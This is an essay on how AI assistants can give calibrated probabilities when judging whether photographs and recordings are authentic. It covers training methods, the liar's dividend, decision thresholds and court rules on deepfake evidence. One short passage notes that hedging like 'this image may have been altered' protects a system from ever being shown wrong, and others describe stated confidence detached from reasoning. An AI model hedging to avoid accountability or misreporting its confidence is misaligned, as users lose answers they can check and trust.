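In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one medical example, the model gave 40% to tuberculosis and 30% each to pneumonia and bronchitis.

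On the medical questions, where more than one diagnosis could be right, the calibration error for the model's first answer was only 0.01. But that answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer, so listing alternatives may make the first answer less accurate.

The method worked less well on questions with missing evidence. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. This shouldn't be a problem for the categories authentic, edited, synthetic and miscontextualised if each item has one main category, because their probabilities should then add up to 100%. But a model asked "Which flood does this show?" might divide 100% between 2019 and 2021 when the photograph is from neither year.

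### Labels that keep disagreement

Fine-tuning usually gives each example a single correct label. For the picture that three of five reviewers called edited and two called authentic, the majority label would teach the model to answer "edited" with complete confidence. A *soft label* keeps the split, and the model minimises

penalty = −[0.6 × ln(probability of edited) + 0.4 × ln(probability of authentic)]

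As when a test scores an assistant against each reviewer, the best answer is 60% edited and 40% authentic.

Soft labels are most useful for questions that no document can settle, such as why someone edited a picture. Nguyen and colleagues asked two reviewers to judge the purpose of 200 edits. The reviewers agreed on 79% of them and often declined to decide. For facts about a picture's origin, an original file or a record of how someone made the picture is better evidence than a vote among reviewers.

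### Adjusting probabilities afterwards

A developer can also correct a finished model without retraining it. *Temperature scaling* raises each category's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. With two categories and a temperature of 2, for example, 95% becomes 81%. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the best log score on examples with known answers.

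The adjustment never changes which category is most likely, and it works only if the original probabilities are informative. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), a model reasoned to a conclusion such as "the detection is malicious" before writing its label. Once it had stated the conclusion, it gave the matching label a probability close to 100%, whether the conclusion was right or wrong. The researchers therefore trained a second model to read the case, the reasoning and the label, and used its probability that the label was correct instead. Damani and colleagues point out that this approach is expensive because it requires training and running two large models.

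*Conformal prediction* produces a list of possible categories. Suppose a developer wants the list to include the true category at least 90% of the time. They run the assistant on pictures with known answers and choose a probability cut-off that the true category reaches in slightly more than 90% of cases. For a new picture, the assistant lists every category whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 10%, the Varnley verdict becomes "miscontextualised or authentic", since these had probabilities of 80% and 15%.

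The 90% guarantee applies only if new pictures resemble the known ones. It is also an average, so the list could include the true category for 98% of authentic pictures but only 60% of edited ones. Setting a separate cut-off for each category helps reduce this gap if there are enough examples of each.

### Training on what a listener concludes

A verdict of "probably" is of little use if readers take it to mean "certainly". Damani and colleagues explain that LACIE, a method from 2024, therefore makes a model's reward depend on how confident a listener is in its answer. According to Tan, Lin and colleagues, LACIE led the model to abstain more often when it was unsure.

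A related aim, *linguistic calibration*, is to match the wording of an answer to how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues describe an earlier version in which a separate program estimates the confidence and the model learns to write an answer that fits it. Another method uses the Brier score of readers' own estimates as the training reward as well as a test.

Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so another model usually has to stand in for the listener. This works only if the model makes the same mistakes as people when interpreting phrases. For example, a simulated listener might treat "weak evidence of editing" as slight evidence of editing, so training would reward the phrase, even though many people read such wording as evidence against editing.

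### What researchers have trained on images

Training a model to give calibrated probabilities of authenticity seems to be rare or untried. The closest work either calibrates answers about images for other purposes or trains models to judge authenticity without calibrating their verdicts.

*VL-Calibration* is in the first group. It trains a model to give separate confidences for its visual perception and its reasoning. The training took about 450 hours on an H200 chip for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,900 for a larger one, which many companies could afford. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains models to attach a confidence either to a whole report on a medical scan or to each sentence. Sentence-level confidence would suit the Varnley photograph, because an assistant could be sure about the street but not the date.

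In the second group, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on reviewed investigations of whether images were true, but the model gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Nguyen and colleagues built a detector that scores whether a photograph has been edited, but they measured how well the score ranks photographs, not whether it works as a probability.

### An illustrative training set

The sketch below illustrates an untested combination of methods from several of these studies. It starts with photographs whose history is known, makes several versions of each scene, and labels each version separately for each question.

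| Version of the Mill Street photograph | Did a camera record the scene? | Is its meaning unchanged? | Is the caption right? | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original with its true date | Yes | Yes | Yes | What ordinary photographs look like |
| Original that passed through an AI editor without a meaningful change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Traces of an editing tool don't prove deception |
| Original with the water raised | Yes | No | Yes | A real photograph can be misleading |
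| Synthetic picture of the same flood | No | Does not apply | Yes | A true event can have an invented picture |
| Original with a false date, and an older copy in the search results | Yes | Yes | No | A search can disprove a caption |
| The same, with the older copy removed | Yes | Yes | No | Doubt, when the evidence is missing |

The last row imitates the missing paragraphs in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. Suppose 30% of the pictures captioned "this morning" are older, and the assistant has no evidence to tell which. Training with a proper score then teaches it to give each caption a 70% chance of being right, even though every label is yes or no. An assistant could instead learn to answer "not enough information" with complete confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open which is better. The illustration keeps the probabilities and adds a separate question about whether the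 evidence is good enough to act on.

The share of fakes should also vary between groups of training pictures. One group of refund photographs might contain 1% fakes and another 50%, with each group's rate stated in the instructions. The assistant would then have to combine that rate with what it sees in the picture. If half of all the training pictures were fake, it might learn to assume that rate everywhere.

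The versions must not differ in ways that give the answer away. Nguyen and colleagues gave photographs and edits similar sizes, resampled both and saved them with the same final compression. They checked that file properties alone could hardly separate the two, with AUCs of 53% and 54%. All versions of a scene should also be in the same set, whether training or test, because a model could otherwise recognise Mill Street instead of judging the picture.

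### New generators and invented reasons

Even a carefully matched training set doesn't guarantee good calibration on the output of new tools. On written questions, the calibration error of a model trained with the calibration reward rose from 0.03 to 0.21 when the questions were unfamiliar. Detectors trained on Nano Banana's edits had similar trouble with edits made by another tool.

Training on originals that have passed through an editor may help only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues added 3,000 pairs labelled authentic, each including a picture that Nano Banana had edited and whose edit they had then undone. The model's AUC on the other editor's pictures rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, but it still responded to Nano Banana's traces almost as strongly as before. It seems more promising to train on many editors and generators and keep some aside to test how much less confident the model should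 be on unfamiliar tools.

Training a model to explain its verdicts can also make them worse. The small model by Nguyen and colleagues that reached an AUC of 93.1% gave only a verdict and the edited regions. A version that wrote its reasons first scored 53.1%, close to guessing. In the training examples, the reasons pointed to a region whenever the verdict was "edited" and never when it was "authentic", so the model's first sentence almost determined its verdict. When the researchers gave the model the reasoning for a different picture, its verdict matched that reasoning every time.

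Training the model to write its verdict before its explanation, and giving the verdict more weight in training, raised the AUC to 87.2%. But an explanation written after the verdict can't affect it, and may be no more informative than GPT-5.1's stock phrases about evidence photographs.

Stated confidence can be just as detached from the reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues changed the visual part of a model's reasoning and measured how far its confidence shifted. The confidence barely shifted in about 64% to 73% of cases in the original model, and in about 70% to 79% after training with *VL-Calibration*. Developers can test for this by removing the 2019 newspaper picture from the search results and checking whether the assistant's 80% for the Varnley photograph falls.

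## When is a plain yes or no the better answer?

A plain yes or no is enough when the evidence is so strong that knowing the exact probability would not change what anyone does. Once Lead Stories had found the original photograph of Trump walking alone, "No, JFK Jr. was not there" left out nothing useful. A valid provenance record that labels a whole scene as AI-generated can settle whether a camera recorded it just as firmly. Adding "99.8%" to such an answer could even mislead people by making a settled question look open.

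There are also reasons to prefer a flat answer when some doubt remains.

### Danger and evasion

Someone in danger may not have time to weigh probabilities. If the daughter gets the Varnley photograph with a message telling residents to leave, the assistant should first say, "Ring your mother now." That unhedged advice would be right even if the photograph were probably from 2019.

Hedging can also protect a system from being wrong, because "This image may have been altered" is true of almost any image. A plain "edited" can turn out to be false, and anyone can count how often that happens. Probabilities can be tested too, but only across many answers, so a user who gets a single "60%" can't show that it was wrong, whether or not the image was edited.

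Vague answers can do harm as well, as with the false headlines that people believed more after ChatGPT was unsure about them.

### The liar's dividend

The most serious argument for a plain yes or no is that doubt about genuine evidence helps the people whom the evidence incriminates. When Jim Fouts, an American mayor, faced recordings of himself insulting women and Black people, he called them "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more credibly deny a real recording. If an assistant says "I can't rule out AI" about that recording, the person can quote the answer to support the denial.

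*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability, namely the chance that a viewer should still give to a genuine recording being fake after it has passed a platform's detector. Suppose the detector misses 40% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings (all figures here are invented). By Bayes' rule, someone who thinks that 10% of political recordings are fake should put the chance at

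(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 4%

Someone who thinks half of them are fake should put it at 29%. So the liar gains when many people believe fakes are common, whether or not they are right.

Signatures make some genuine recordings harder to dismiss as fake and others easier. If 80% of genuine recordings carried a signature that nobody could forge, a liar would gain nothing by denying a signed one. But the chance that an unsigned recording is fake would rise from 4% to 18%, so a liar could more easily deny genuine recordings from the many witnesses whose phones can't sign them.

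The denial itself should count for little, since guilty people have a reason to deny genuine recordings too. If people deny 95% of fakes and 80% of genuine recordings, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which raises a 10% chance that the recording is fake to less than 12%.

### Does crying "deepfake" work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a former politician had made offensive remarks. They then saw either no response or one that the researchers had written for the politician. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others blamed political opponents.

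Compared with silence, both strategies for responding to a written report raised support for the politician, by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

Calling a video a deepfake helped the politician in only one of four tests. The gain was 0.14 standard deviations, in a November 2022 test where the politician blamed opponents. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% in February 2021 to 8% by then. That might explain the change, but so might the election that had just taken place.

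In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation won more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a simple denial. Some of the dividend may therefore come from lying in general rather than from mentioning misinformation.

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested video again in early 2024, with 182 participants recruited through German-language sites. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

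| Politician | Response | Leadership ability (1–7) | Is the clip manipulated? (1 = no, 4 = undecided, 7 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dade Phelan | "Deepfake" | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Dade Phelan | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Robin Comey | "Deepfake" | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Robin Comey | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The lie clearly helped, but this contradicts the earlier video results less directly than it seems to, because Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, whereas here the alternative was an apology, which confirms the accusation. Doubt about the clip accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may reflect the harm done by apologising. Still, viewers of Phelan's clip were on average undecided about it even after reading his apology, so genuine video may be less convincing than it was in 2021.

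There is some evidence that a firm correction helps. When Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's claim with a fact check rejecting it, the gain in support disappeared. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, so the fact check had little to remove.

Neither study tested an AI assistant's answer. A correct "this recording is genuine" would presumably weaken a false denial more than "probably genuine" would. But a plain yes or no can also help a liar when it is wrong, as Grok's was about the Glasgow fire. The better defence is for the assistant not to add doubt that the evidence doesn't support. It should say so plainly if it has found the original file, and it shouldn't treat the existence of deepfakes as evidence about a particular recording.

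### The probability at which to act

The case for leaving the decision to the user is that two people can reasonably act differently on the same probability. Let *p* be the probability that an item is fake. Treating it as fake is a mistake if it is genuine, so the expected cost of doing so is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Accepting it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Treating it as fake is better when

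p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. The table uses invented figures for them and assumes the Varnley picture is 60% likely to be fake, where "fake" means that it doesn't show this morning's flood as it was.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above | At 60% |
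|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newsroom holds the picture back | 1 (a true story runs late) | 4 (it misleads its readers) | 20% | Hold it back |
| An insurer accuses the bakery of fraud | 9 (it accuses an honest customer) | 1 (it pays a false claim) | 90% | Don't accuse |
| The daughter ignores the picture | 99 (her mother gets no warning) | 1 (a needless call) | 99% | Ring |

Answering "fake" would suit the newsroom but could lead the insurer to accuse an honest baker. The assistant would protect the baker by answering "real", but the newsroom could then put a false picture on the front page. The assistant could avoid both mistakes by reporting the 60%.

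The insurer can also investigate. Suppose an inspection would settle the matter at a cost of 0.3 on the same scale. At a 60% probability of a fake, accusing the customer has an expected cost of 3.6 and paying the claim 0.6, so inspecting is the best choice. The same is true whenever the probability is between 30% and about 97%, but if the AI has to answer yes or no, the insurer can't tell whether the probability falls in that range.

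Every yes-or-no verdict requires a threshold, and for an AI assistant the developer usually sets it, perhaps without intending to. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested called a photograph synthetic only when the evidence was strong. The researchers consider this threshold safe for everyday use, because the models rarely label an honest person's photograph synthetic, but wrong for authenticating evidence, because the models miss most forgeries.

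If an assistant leaves the decision to users, many can't put numbers on how bad each possible mistake would be, and some will treat 60% as a yes. The assistant can help by asking what the answer is for, or by saying what the probability justifies: "That is enough to hold the picture back, but not to accuse anyone."

### How courts divide the question

Courts have to reach firm decisions on uncertain evidence, and they do it in stages. In US federal courts, a judge first makes a yes-or-no decision about whether the jury may see an exhibit. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that party claims. If the judge admits the video, the jury decides how much weight to give it, and may give it very little.

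Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises the objection that this arrangement assumes judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least notice when they can't. The people Tan and colleagues tested were right only 65% of the time, although they saw each picture without the testimony and case file that a jury would have.

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a landlord-tenant case in a California state court, shows how a judge can move from graded findings to a flat outcome. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski examined the plaintiffs' exhibits one by one:

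- She found that two videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas, were deepfakes. The mouth movements didn't match the words, and the voice and gestures differed from those in a third video that appeared to be real.
- She found that someone had altered another exhibit by inserting a man in colour into a black-and-white doorbell-camera picture.
- She concluded that two more exhibits, which purported to show online chats, were AI-generated "or, at least, were materially altered".
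- She suspected other exhibits but left them undecided, because the court lacked the time, money and expertise to analyse them.

On September 9, 2025, the judge ended the plaintiffs' case because they had intentionally submitted false evidence. She did not settle whether the chats were synthetic or edited, or resolve her doubts about the remaining exhibits. She declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she considered too severe. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) reported in November that she had upheld the sanction.

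Missing a fake can be just as serious. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors charged someone after an informant gave the government fabricated recordings. The government later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings.

### The proposed US rules

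The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has prepared a rule for deepfakes but hasn't proposed adopting it. In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee is keeping its draft, Rule 901(c), ready in case the problem grows. It has two steps:

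1. A party that calls an exhibit an AI fabrication must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree.
2. If it does, the party offering the exhibit must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step raises the usual standard to just over 50%, the formula's threshold when both mistakes are equally serious. The first step reflects the committee's view that a bare claim of "deepfake" shouldn't put the court and the other party to the expense of an inquiry. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that an unsupported objection would already fail in most federal courtrooms. The draft doesn't directly address the wider risk that jurors will stop trusting any recording, which the committee calls the liar's dividend. In its note, the committee says judges can already stop lawyers from baselessly suggesting that no recording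 can be trusted.

A separate draft, Rule 707, covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. It would presumably apply to a chatbot's judgment of whether a photograph is authentic. The party would have to show that the system is reliable, usually through an expert. The committee revised this draft in May 2026 but chose to consult specialists before seeking further public comment. Neither rule is in force, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 to examine whether either is needed.

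Canadian courts face the same choice. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, Lee (2026) explains that the Council advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

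Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, proposes a similar test for the International Criminal Court, under which anyone who objects to an item would have to give a specific reason to doubt it. He wants this requirement to be easy to meet, because proving a forgery can take original files and experts that a defence team can't afford, and because the court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. A false objection can help the side that makes it even if it fails, since it costs little and may force the other side into an expensive investigation. In Dashti's scheme, a detector's result is one piece of context and can't decide the matter alone.

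When someone says that a recording is fake, an assistant could likewise ask what specifically suggests that, and barely change its estimate if the only answer is that AI can make such recordings.

### What developers ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (May 2024). The Brier score gives the same order. If a confident answer counts as 100%, a hedged one as 80% and no answer as 50%, the penalties are 0, 0.04, 0.25, 0.64 and 1. The ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Later versions add that, as a rule of thumb, a model should mention its uncertainty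 when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. In the flood example, 60% and 95% might lead to the same phone call but to different decisions by an insurer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, to avoid deliberate vagueness (though it may openly decline to answer), and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Together these principles favour stating clearly what the evidence supports, including the doubt, over giving a forced yes or a string of "may" and "might".

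Neither the constitution nor the 2024 or 2025 version of the Model Spec has specific rules for judging whether a photograph, video or document is authentic. Developers would still have to decide, for instance, whether a genuine photograph with a false date counts as "real".

### Putting the conclusion first

An answer can give a plain conclusion first, then a graded verdict and the reasons for it. For the Varnley photograph, the assistant could write: "This is probably an old photograph, not one of this morning's flood. I'm about 80% sure, because a newspaper seems to have printed the same picture in 2019, though the copy I found is blurred. I haven't checked whether Varnley is flooding today, so I'd ring your mother."

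This answer gives hurried readers a conclusion they can act on and careful readers something to check. A bare "no" gives careful readers nothing to check, and a list of four percentages leaves hurried readers to work out the conclusion themselves. Many people will read only the first sentence or pass on a screenshot of it, so that sentence has to include "probably" and say that the problem is the date. An answer that opens with "No" and explains three lines later that the photograph is genuine would mislead the same readers that a bare "no" would.

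Professional fact checks that opened with a flat verdict worked well in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, but those verdicts were always right. Nobody appears to have tested whether the conclusion or the grade should come first when the evidence is a picture. An assistant that reports its conclusion first can still investigate before it decides.

The first sentence of the assistant's answer should depend on the evidence. If the assistant finds a sharp copy of the newspaper picture that matches in every detail, it can drop the percentage and write "This photograph is from 2019". If it puts 45% on 2019 and 40% on this morning, "probably from 2019" would be wrong, and it should write "I can't tell whether this is from 2019 or this morning". It can then ask for the original file, which would help the insurer more than a guess.
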